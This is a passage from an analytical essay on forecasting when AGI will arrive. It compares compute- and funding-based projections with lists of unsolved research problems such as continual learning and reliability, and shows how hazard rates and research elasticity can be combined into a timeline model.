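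Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because the tasks AI can complete at 80% reliability are shorter today, so more of the remaining growth has to happen after the slowdown.

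The delays would be even longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. A curve that allows for flattening fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and implies a delay of seven years instead of two for one-week tasks.

METR's measurements in 2026 make these dates look too late. The best time horizon rose from just over two hours to at least 16 in less than a year, which is roughly three doublings, or one every four months or faster. A working month is about 160 hours, so reaching it would take only one more tenfold increase. Even if the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, that would take 23 months, until spring 2028, which is about when the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins. Most of the four-year delay would then disappear without any change to the model.

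Faster growth in compute could explain part of the acceleration. Epoch AI more recently estimated that spending on compute, including compute for serving customers, grows about 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much compute every year, their physical compute grows 4.2-fold and 5.6-fold a year. If horizons grew as fast as compute, they would double every 5.8 months at OpenAI's pace and every 4.8 months at Anthropic's. Both doubling times are shorter than seven months, but longer than the one METR measured after the acceleration.

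Some of the rest may come from inference compute, which a model uses while it works on a task. Whitfill and colleagues count research compute but not inference compute. In February, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because developers were spending more on each task. Better algorithms could also have contributed, and the 16-hour figure is uncertain.

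The year's results don't test the claim that slower compute growth would bring slower progress, because compute growth did not slow. The dates also depend on OpenAI's budget. If OpenAI spends enough to keep compute on its previous trend after 2028, the model predicts no delay.

### Money and researchers until about 2030

In early 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argued that growing funding and staff would sustain AI progress until about 2030, when that growth would run into limits. He estimated that effective compute was growing 12-fold a year, with a factor of 4 from training compute and a factor of 3 from better algorithms. At that rate, effective compute grows 300,000-fold, the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in about five years. Todd expected developers to repeat that increase by about 2028.

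He also expected progress from teaching models to reason, giving them longer to think and connecting them to tools. Some of these methods were still cheap. The training stage that taught DeepSeek's R1 to reason probably used about $1 million of compute, so a large developer could spend a thousand times as much on it.

Todd thought companies could afford a $10 billion training run by 2028. But another tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that trillions. At early 2025 rates of chip sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would use 40%. The chipmaker TSMC could make five times as many AI chips by switching capacity from phones, but making 50 times as many would be extremely difficult. Developers would also run short of researchers, because no field can recruit for long at the pace of OpenAI,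 which had grown from about 300 employees to about 3,000 in four years.

Todd therefore expected growth to slow between 2028 and 2032. If compute and algorithms each improved by only 50% a year after that, another 300,000-fold increase would take 15 to 16 years. Either AI would be good enough by about 2030 to pay for or speed up its own development, or progress would become much slower. He thought the two outcomes were about equally likely, though he said his estimate varied from 30% to 80% depending on the day.

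AI has so far progressed faster than he projected. He extrapolated the trend to time horizons of six hours at the end of 2026, but METR had already measured longer ones by May.

Todd's claim that the yearly chance of AGI will drop after about 2030 is harder to assess. It makes sense if AGI requires some unknown amount of effective compute, because developers pass many possible thresholds each year when compute grows 12-fold a year, and fewer when growth slows. (Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast, tried to estimate the threshold from comparisons with the brain.) But if AGI depends on a particular discovery, the yearly chance need not drop, because more researchers would be looking for it in 2032 than in 2026, even if their number had stopped growing.

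Whether the money lasts until 2030 depends on revenue. In a company post discussed in the forum thread, OpenAI claimed that compute produces better models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. The post showed compute and revenue both tripling every year. Ord found the match suspiciously close and thought revenue probably determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, rather than the reverse. He didn't believe ten times the compute in one year would have produced ten times the revenue.

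Ben West, another participant, described a reason for doubt that he himself thought too simple to be plausible. Employers pay people by the hour, so a task that takes twice as long should be worth about twice as much. On that basis, the 2.8-fold longer horizon from Whitfill and colleagues' slope would not pay for ten times the compute. The argument probably is too simple, because a company may gain very little from an AI system that needs help every hour and a great deal from one that can finish a project alone. Better algorithms also reduce the cost of reaching any given horizon.

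Ord expects scaling to continue, but his rough guess is that its contribution to progress will halve, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Developers are running out of high-quality text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, had room for about another tenfold increase before it used as much compute as training on text. After that, developers would have to expand both together. Ord accepts that a new method of scaling could take over, but thinks forecasters should not assume one will always arrive in time.

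### Do obstacles attract the money to remove them?

Supporters of the funding view argue that even if AGI needs a new idea, money could help find it. If researchers agreed that one problem, such as continual learning, was the main thing holding AI back, laboratories that can raise tens of billions of dollars would hire people from every field that might help, including mathematics and neurobiology. Most of these people might achieve nothing useful, but investors could tolerate that because solving the problem would be worth so much.

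Scott Alexander makes a related argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on his blog in 2026. He accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how long a replacement would take. His starting point is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a number of years will probably last about as many again. In the version that fits his figures, if t years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of another within x years is:

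**chance = x / (t + x)**

Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important advance in the next three years is 3/12, or 25%. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. People who think language models are sufficient expect similarly early dates.

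This calculation doesn't depend on money, so it would give the same 25% if AI companies had a tenth of their budgets. The next important advance also may not be the one that AGI needs. Alexander thinks growth in the number of researchers will make the wait shorter than the rule implies, but he does not estimate by how much. Such an estimate would require the research elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when research inputs rise by 1%.

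Money matters more in another part of his argument. If language models stopped improving, he thinks laboratories would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already know about, then scale up whichever worked. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. Now that the data centers exist, developers could give a promising method enormous amounts of compute almost immediately. Ord agrees that, for this reason, a more efficient way of learning could produce a sudden jump in capability.

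In one encouraging precedent, chatbots seemed to be improving more slowly in 2024, and then reasoning models produced large gains within months. But reasoning was an unusually convenient problem, because developers could train models on mathematics and programming questions whose answers a computer can check. They have no equally easy way to tell whether a model has learned something lasting from months of work.

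Alexander says that laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving, yet he expects them to have workable alternatives ready if the improvement stops. A laboratory that had neglected those alternatives might need years of basic research before it had one that worked. Funding can shift to a problem once people recognize it, but how quickly they solve it still depends on the kind of problem.

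### When money cannot buy compute quickly

Even a developer with unlimited funds has to wait for data centers. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that larger investments take longer to turn into working compute. It estimated the lead time, which runs from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, for different sizes of investment:

| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time in years |
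|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Overall, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project. (The essay uses eight months in its closing caveats, where it also calls four months plausible.) The wait also affects how much investors will spend. They don't know what a thousand times as much compute would earn, so they prefer to pay for a tenfold increase, see how well the resulting models sell, and then decide about the next one. Longer projects delay each of these decisions.

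OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made this argument, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. The largest training runs could keep growing for another year or two, because developers could give them a bigger share of the compute they already had. Developers would then run fewer experiments, which would probably slow algorithmic progress.

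Developers can sometimes build data centers much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI finished the first part of its Colossus data center in 122 days, while projects of that size usually take one to two years. A government that treated AI as a wartime project might shorten other delays. But power plants and chip factories take years to build, and manufacturers can't expand memory production much faster because it also requires specialized factories.

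Growth in OpenAI's spending on compute has sped up since the essay appeared, from a factor of 2.2 a year to about 3. This is evidence against an early slowdown but not against the longer-term argument, because much of the capacity that came into use in 2026 must have been ordered at least a year earlier. Microsoft's trouble with late suppliers shows that supply limits are already affecting some projects.

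During a shortage, spending figures can also exaggerate progress. If companies double their spending on chips while prices rise by half, they get only a third more chips. Forecasters looking two or three years ahead can avoid some of this error by counting data centers under construction and chips on order. Those counts are less useful for the 2030s, when compute will depend on factories and power plants that companies have not yet decided to build.

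## The case for tracking named problems

Critics of the funding view prefer to list named problems, which are specific technical shortcomings that they think stand between current systems and AGI, and track how quickly researchers solve them.

Their main argument is that a capability that needs several parts arrives only when the last part does:

**arrival date = latest of the dates on which the parts arrive**

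Suppose an AI office worker needs to write well, use a computer reliably and learn on the job. AI can already write well. If developers solve computer use in 2028 and learning in 2040, the office worker won't be ready until 2040. Extra money might bring computer use forward to 2027, but that wouldn't make the office worker ready any sooner. Someone who followed total spending or average test scores would see rapid progress for years and expect the finished system far too early.

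The argument assumes that every part is necessary. If developers find a good enough workaround for a missing part, that part no longer delays progress. A forecaster also has to know which parts are missing and roughly how hard they are to build. Three lists that appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 agree fairly well on which parts are missing, but not on how hard they are to build.

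### Bouchard's six problems

In November 2025 Bouchard named six basic research problems that people must solve before they can build AGI, a system that thinks, plans and learns as competently as a human.

One unsolved problem is hierarchical planning, which means handling tasks that contain other tasks. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which may include stepping over a cat and stopping if it gets up. Another is continual learning. Current models learn only during training.

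Learning from video is hard because video has no equivalent of a word. A language model can assign a probability to each possible next token, but a video frame has too many possible combinations of pixels for this to work, and a single pixel means almost nothing. To predict what a car will do at a red light, a system probably needs to know what cars and red lights are.

Bouchard's example for data efficiency is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II. It first learned by imitating 971,000 games between people, which at ten minutes each is 18.5 years of nonstop play. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the level of the best human players.

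Generalization is the ability to handle things that the training data cover poorly. Bouchard distinguishes it from being able to do many things. DeepMind's MuZero can play 57 Atari games, but it could not play a 58th if given one.

The last problem is reliability. In 2023, Sutskever said that if language models turned out to be economically disappointing, a lack of reliability would be the most likely reason. Bouchard notes that some jobs require a system to be right 99.999% of the time, and that getting from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% is often intractable.

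Bouchard thinks that language models have made no progress on any of these problems and that AGI is therefore very unlikely within five to ten years. Bouchard won't guess whether it is 30 or 120 years away, because nobody understands the science well enough. Bouchard also refuses to extrapolate slow progress on the six problems into a forecast of centuries, since a trend means little without an explanation of what causes it.

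This is more cautious than Bouchard's estimate of "much less than 0.01%" for AGI within a decade, and the list supports the cautious version better. If the science is too obscure for anyone to tell whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away, it is hard to see how anyone could be more than 99.99% confident that it won't arrive within ten.

Bouchard wants people to judge progress by reading the research, and compares measuring it too early to defining happiness as how often someone smiles in a day. The worry is reasonable, because a model can do well on a benchmark without solving the problem the benchmark was meant to represent. But two people can read the same papers and disagree indefinitely. To settle the disagreement, they would need a resolution criterion, which is an observable result, fixed in advance, that counts as solving the problem. For generalization, Bouchard's remark about MuZero suggests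 requiring that a system learn an unfamiliar game about as well as a person does in the same number of hours.

### AISI's indicators of progress

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, attached observable signs of progress to its list of problems. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, October 2025), which AISI published, draws on a literature review, expert interviews and an internal workshop. It gives eight indicators of progress, covering performance on certain kinds of task, reliability, adaptability and original insight. AISI's shorter account, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), describes six limitations.

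AI systems do worse on tasks whose results are hard to check. A business strategy, for example, may take years to succeed or fail, and people may still disagree about which decision was responsible. AISI suggests watching for AI systems to win competitions that need human judges, such as essay prizes.

Systems also struggle with tasks that take people more than a few hours and with messy real-world settings. The indicator for long tasks is METR's time horizon. For real-world settings, AISI looks at field tests. In one test, Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a vending machine, and the business didn't make a profit.

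For reliability, AISI points to tests of long chains of reasoning and of hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true. It warns that hallucinations may not always reflect a lack of ability, because training can reward confident claims. If so, developers might reduce them by changing the rewards.

Adaptability means learning on the job, and AISI would look for models that update their own parameters in real applications as well as in laboratory demonstrations. As evidence of original insight, it would look for AI-written papers in leading journals and AI-generated hypotheses that hold up more often.

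AISI mostly interviewed experts who expect scaling to be enough for AGI, so even fairly optimistic people recognize these limitations. AISI thinks systems need further advances on all of them before they can reliably automate most cognitive labor, but it gives no date. Heitmann and colleagues attribute much of the progress so far to more compute and are unsure how much of the remaining progress will need new fundamental research. A forecaster could therefore accept the whole list and still expect spending to resolve most of it.

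### Ten abilities and three sizes of advance

The third list, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), includes a way to score models. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills, and anyone can grade a model using the best tests available at the time.

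Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, then asked how large an advance each remaining gap requires. (Khoja also worked on the definition.) They distinguish three sizes:

- "Business-as-usual" research and engineering, which improves systems step by step.
- A "standard breakthrough", comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024.
- A "paradigm shift", which reshapes the whole field as pretrained transformers did.

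Their verdicts appear here beside the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Already above human level |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Already at human level |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Already at human level |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Business as usual |
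| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Standard breakthrough |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Business as usual |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Business as usual |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

The evidence for "business as usual" is better in some rows than in others. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in one test, but Anthropic's models hallucinated far less often, so at least one developer already knew how to reduce the problem. On part of a spatial reasoning test, scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o to 70.8% for GPT-5 in 15 months, against a human average of 88.9%. Both results are good reasons to expect more progress from existing methods.

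The case for world modeling, an intuitive grasp of how physical objects behave, is much weaker. When researchers asked the best models whether the events in videos were physically possible, the models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott admit that researchers such as Yann LeCun think world modeling may need more fundamental advances. They still expect ordinary engineering to help, because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once.

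They think only long-term memory storage, their category for continual learning, needs a breakthrough. Khoja personally estimates a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

Such a model would need continual learning. Memory storage is worth 10 points, and even a model with full marks everywhere else would need more than half of them. But this difficulty can be hard to see in total scores. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 had 29 months earlier, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 95% in about September 2028, close to Khoja's median date. None of those 30 points came from memory storage, where a straight line through the two models' scores would stay at zero.

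Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves. A system with a score of 90% and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and they compare a mind to an engine whose worst components limit its power. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turned the comparison into a formula:

**score = (average of s^p)^(1/p)**

Here s stands for the score on each ability, and p sets how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. When p is 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls the weakest scores count for more. At p = −1 GPT-5 scores zero. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (He puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58%, a point above the published total.)

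If GPT-5's memory storage improved from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points. At p = 0, where the formula gives the geometric mean, its score would jump from 16% to about 55%. The size of that jump is partly artificial, because the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, and Fourati gets 16% only by replacing zeros with a millionth. If he had used a thousandth, the starting score would have been about twice as high.

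Under the strictest version of the weakest-part argument, only the lowest score would count. As Fourati notes, that score changes only when the worst ability improves, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero even though other abilities improved from one to the other. For most purposes the full set of ten scores is more useful than any single number, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting it.

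### Similar gaps, opposite forecasts

The entries in the three lists correspond only roughly, but most of the gaps appear in more than one:

| Gap | Bouchard | AISI | Khoja and Hiscott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning after deployment | Continual learning | Adaptability | Memory storage (standard breakthrough) |
| Frequent mistakes | Reliability | Reliability | Hallucinations (business as usual) |
| Long tasks | Hierarchical planning | Tasks that take people a long time | Planning (GPT-5 has full marks) |
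| Unfamiliar situations | Generalization | Complex environments, original insight | On-the-spot reasoning (business as usual) |
| The physical world | Learning from video | | World modeling (business as usual) |
| Learning from few examples | Data efficiency | | |

Bouchard thinks AGI within five to ten years is very unlikely, while Khoja gives even odds of a near-perfect score in a little over three years. They disagree partly because their lists of problems differ, but they would still disagree if continual learning were the only problem listed. Bouchard considers it an unsolved question in basic science with no precedent to guide a forecast. Khoja and Hiscott think it may need only one advance about as big as the first reasoning models.

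Neither side has much evidence about how hard continual learning will be to solve. Khoja and Hiscott call it the most uncertain gap. They are hopeful because leading laboratories are giving it attention and resources, and because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that many ideas close to current methods might work. Part of their case that the problem is tractable therefore relies on company spending, the kind of evidence that a list of problems was supposed to replace. Their comparison with reasoning models may also be too favorable, since developers could train those models on questions with checkable answers.

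Bouchard relies on the lack of progress so far. That is some evidence of difficulty, but reasoning models went from not existing to working well quickly.

People who share a list of problems can still describe them very differently. In their definition paper, Hendrycks and colleagues include hallucinations, spatial navigation and world models among the "grand challenges" on the way to AGI. Khoja and Hiscott class all three as regular research and engineering, although Khoja helped write the definition and Hendrycks contributed to their article. The two labels may describe the same amount of work, but readers could infer very different dates from them.

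The two sides also disagree about what would count as a solution. A model with a large context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) can keep notes on a project there instead of learning anything lasting. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and think it is expensive and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks, but AISI counts better use of context windows as one possible route to adaptability. If that route works for a job lasting months, employers may not care that the model never learned the way a person does, and developers could reach much the same result without a breakthrough.

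The forecasts have different targets. The memory tests check whether a model can recall yesterday's grocery list or apply a formatting rule from earlier in the week. A model could pass all of them in 2028 and still need 60,000 years of practice to master a new game. Khoja's forecast would then have been right, but Bouchard could still reasonably deny that AGI had arrived.

### Finding the problems that unlock others

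A plain list also leaves out how the problems affect one another. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a method for finding the advances that would make many others possible, which they called canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts for dates, because these show that experts disagree but not why, or what would change their minds.

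Researchers first ask experts what AI is missing, keeping each question within the expert's own field. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines seem to lack. The researchers then turn the answers into milestones.

Next, experts draw a map with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A would allow further progress on B. They may draw separate maps and merge them, or argue about a single map and vote. Finally, they identify as canaries the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or lie on the only path to something important.

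Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with interviews with 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields about what kept machine learning from matching an average adult on economically relevant tasks. From their map, they proposed three canaries. The first was flexible memory, the ability to store and reuse knowledge, which they thought would make continual learning possible, among other things. The second was the ability to represent the separate elements of a situation and recombine them, which might underlie grammar and mathematical reasoning. The third was the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

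The example map is weaker than the method it illustrates. Experts supplied the limitations, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew all the arrows themselves, and they describe the map as "far from definitive". They also accept that only a trial can show how accurate such maps are, and that a good map might speed up AI research by helping people choose what to work on.

The last problem to be solved determines the date of AGI, as the weakest-part argument holds, but solving an earlier one may give the best warning. If flexible memory does unlock continual learning, a forecaster who watches only continual learning will see no progress for years and then have little time to react. Linked problems may also be solved in quick succession, so a long list of unsolved problems doesn't necessarily mean AGI is far off.

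More recently, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed researchers about what evidence would considerably change their minds. Coding ability came up most often, and one participant suggested a system that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Another would look for AI that made researchers ten times as productive. People could agree more easily that these milestones had been reached than that a model had acquired flexible memory, but the milestones reveal less about which advance might come next.

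### What a list assumes about intelligence

A forecast based on a list of missing parts depends on what the list's writer thinks intelligence consists of. Bouchard puts hierarchical planning first. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning 1 point out of 100, and GPT-5 already gets that point. Their sample question asks for a two-week itinerary that fits the available flights, which is a very different task from making a sandwich while working around a moving cat.

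Adopting an established theory still leaves a choice about which abilities to count. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard account of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes only five domains from the same theory but includes sensory and motor skills, on the grounds that having a body is central to human thought. Current systems would probably look further from AGI on that list than on the one Hendrycks and colleagues used.

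The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. The account with 16 abilities treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had counted them as one, GPT-5 would have scored about 61%.

Psychologists identified the abilities in the theory by studying how people's test scores differ, so the method is also likely to miss anything that nearly every adult does equally well. Stepping around a cat is probably one example, and such abilities may be the hardest for machines.

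*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) defends the ten abilities by pointing out that psychologists had settled the structure before anyone used it to judge AI. Nobody can therefore quietly drop an ability because a model is bad at it. But the tests and weights were chosen later, and whoever chose them should disclose those choices. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that other weights would be reasonable.

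Funding forecasts also rest on a theory of intelligence, since predicting AGI from effective compute assumes that some amount of compute is enough. In a list of named problems, each assumption is at least visible as a separate entry, so a critic can reject one and keep the rest.

The weakest-part argument depends on each entry in a list being necessary, and nobody has yet shown this for any list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a different set of ten mental faculties, argues that a system lagging behind people in any of them clearly lacks human generality. It adds that researchers still need experiments to learn how such a weakness would affect practical work. Until they run those experiments, continual learning is the safest entry to track, because Bouchard, some of AISI's experts, and Khoja and Hiscott all consider it necessary for AGI, though they start from different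 ideas of what intelligence is.

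## How to turn a list of problems into a forecast

A list of unsolved problems doesn't include dates, so a forecaster has to estimate how fast researchers will solve each problem, then work out when they will have solved them all. The method is simple, but good numbers for these estimates are hard to find.

### Target, list and criteria

A forecaster starts by defining the target precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it has arrived. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the AI 2027 project, uses a superhuman coder as its target instead of AGI. With 5% of its compute, an AI company could run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human research engineers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) defines AGI as AI that can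 replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet.

Next, the forecaster lists what is needed to reach the target, which depends on the target. An AI that replaces most workers probably needs continual learning, but a superhuman coder might not. One of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) thinks that, in AI research, frequent model updates and very large files of notes might make up for the lack of continual learning.

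Each problem then needs a resolution criterion. For continual learning, a forecaster might require that an AI system start an unfamiliar office job and, after three months without retraining by its developer, make no more mistakes than a person with three months' practice. She should also decide in advance who will run the test.

### Hazard rates and half-lives

A problem's hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that researchers solve it, given that it is still open. If the rate is a constant λ per year, the chance that they have solved the problem after t years is:

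**P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)**

The half-life is the time at which this chance reaches 50%, and it equals 0.693/λ. A problem with a half-life of six years has a hazard rate of 0.116, which gives researchers an 11% chance of solving it in any one year.

To choose the rate, a forecaster can start with how often people have solved similar problems (the base rate) and adjust for recent progress. She should also lower her estimate of the rate as years pass without a solution, because the delay suggests that the problem is harder than she thought.

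Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, has a rule for this. He treats each year of AI research as an attempt to build AGI, with a chance of success that is constant but, as Epoch AI notes in its guide to his work, unknown. If the chance in the first year was 1/X and n years have failed, his preferred version puts the chance for the next year at 1/(X + n). It follows that:

**chance within the next x years = x / (X − 1 + n + x)**

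With X = 1, this is the version of Lindy's law that Scott Alexander used to estimate the wait for a new paradigm. Davidson prefers X = 300 and counts from 1956, when AI research began as a field, which gives a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. A first-year chance of 1/2 would have given 20%.

The starting guess matters more than the record of failure when the guess is low. About 65 years of failure lower an initial annual chance of 1/2 to 1/67, but they lower one of 1/300 only to 1/365. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely soon can't justify that only by the fact that nobody has built it yet. They must have thought it very hard to begin with, or have other evidence.

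### Why base rates are thin

Davidson looked for a starting guess in four groups of past projects. He thought the most relevant group was technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, but his estimates of their annual chance of success ranged from a lower bound of 1/3,000 to an optimistic 1/50. The best data were on mathematical conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved. He considered this group the least informative because he doubted that proving a conjecture was much like developing AGI.

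Even the data on conjectures are poor. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the research group AI Impacts recorded when people had posed and settled conjectures listed on Wikipedia. The fitted half-life was 117 years, or a chance of about 1/170 a year. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also used Wikipedia and found 144 conjectures with usable dates, of which mathematicians had settled 60. They could not rule out a constant rate of 1/100 a year, which implies a half-life of 69 years. A conjecture would have about a 6% chance of being settled within ten years on the first estimate and 10% on the second.

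Both estimates probably make the wait look too long, because people remember conjectures that went unproved for decades and forget those proved within a few years. The number of mathematicians has also grown, so a year in 2000 represents far more effort than a year in 1850. Hisano and Sornette thought their data were too sparse and the conditions too changeable to draw a meaningful conclusion.

They still offered a best guess of 41% that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. (This problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) The figure appears to count years that had already passed, which is an easy mistake to make with hazard rates. A constant rate of 1/100 a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem, to 2024. But the first 41 of those years had produced no proof by 2012, and the same rate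 gives only 11% over the remaining 12. The problem was still unsettled at the end of 2024.

Recent AI progress makes the old rates even less reliable. In 2026 AI models solved more than half the problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Scientific American reported that a language model had found original, valid proofs, with little human help, for at least two of the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős left open.

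The problems usually listed for AI have even less of a track record, because few have had a fixed criterion for being solved for long enough to estimate how quickly such problems get solved. A forecaster who gives continual learning a half-life of six years is relying mostly on judgment, so she should try several values and see how much the forecast changes.

### Combining the problems: an invented example

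Suppose that a target needs solutions to three problems, with half-lives of two, four and six years. If the problems are independent, the chance that researchers have solved all of them after t years is the product of the separate chances:

**P(t) = ∏(1 − e^(−λt)), with each problem's own λ**

It is tempting to take the hardest problem's half-life as the answer and forecast six years. But after six years there is only a 28% chance that all three solutions exist:

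| | Solved within 6 years | Solved within 9.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 2 years | 88% | 96% |
| Half-life of 4 years | 65% | 80% |
| Half-life of 6 years | 50% | 65% |
| All three | 28% | 50% |

The median is about 9.2 years, because any one of the three can turn out to be slow.

Real problems are rarely independent. The same researchers work on several at once with the same chips, and one new idea might solve two of them. If good or bad luck on one problem always meant equal luck on the others, the hardest problem would always be solved last, and the median time to solve all three would be six years. In most real cases, the median is probably between 6 and 9.2 years.

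The wait is longer if researchers can't start on one problem until they have solved another. If they have to solve the three problems strictly in order, the waits add up and the median is about 15 years. Cremer and Whittlestone's maps of which advances make others possible could change a forecast substantially, even if the list of problems stayed the same.

The list will also be incomplete. Adding one unlisted problem with a half-life of six years raises the median in the independent case from 9.2 years to about 12.3. If the forecaster thinks there is only an even chance that such a problem exists, the median is 10.7 years. She can't know how much to allow for unlisted problems, but allowing nothing assumes that the list is complete.

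### Updating, and measuring partial progress

The last step is to update the forecast on a schedule, perhaps every six months, instead of whenever a new model makes headlines. At each review, the forecaster checks which criteria AI has met, revises the hazard rates and adds any newly discovered problems. If AI meets every criterion and the target still hasn't arrived, the list was incomplete.

In the invented example, suppose three years pass and researchers solve only the easiest problem. If the other two rates are unchanged, the median wait from that date is 8.8 years, only slightly less than the original 9.2. If they had solved only the hardest problem, the median wait would be 5.2 years. Counting solved problems can therefore be a misleading way to judge how close the target is.

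A constant hazard rate also leaves out partial progress, since it treats a problem as either solved or unsolved. Engineers describe the stages in between with technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA developed in the 1970s and that now has nine levels. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. By level 3 they have shown that the idea can work, by level 6 they have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 9 the technology has worked on a real mission.

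A forecaster could use a similar scale to decide when to raise a hazard rate. A method for continual learning is at an early level when it works in a small laboratory model, and near the top once a company's customers have relied on it for months. The levels are ordered, but they don't measure how long it takes to get from one to the next, and a technology can stay at level 6 for decades.

### Adding money to the same model

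Research elasticity is the percentage rise in the rate of research progress that follows a 1% rise in research inputs, such as researchers' time and compute for experiments. In the example, this means:

**new hazard rate = old hazard rate × (new inputs / old inputs)^elasticity**

If the elasticity is one half, doubling research inputs multiplies each hazard rate by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Every wait shrinks by the same factor, so the median falls from 9.2 years to about 6.5. With an elasticity of zero it would stay at 9.2, and with an elasticity of 1 it would fall to 4.6. (The one half is only an illustration.)

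The two approaches can thus be combined in one model, in which the list describes what researchers still have to do and funding helps determine how fast they do it. The two camps then disagree mostly about how strongly funding affects that speed and how complete the list is.

How much extra funding shortens the forecast depends on which problems it speeds up and how soon. If the extra inputs speed up only the two easier problems, the median falls only to 7.9 years. If they help with all three but take three years to arrive, it falls to 7.4. More spending also doesn't always mean more research inputs. A laboratory that doubles its payroll by paying the same researchers twice as much gets no more research, unless the higher pay keeps them from leaving.

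A single doubling is also different from steady growth. If inputs doubled every year and the elasticity stayed at one half, the median would be about 4.1 years. That is a large effect, but it depends on the funding boom lasting and on each doubling helping as much as the one before.

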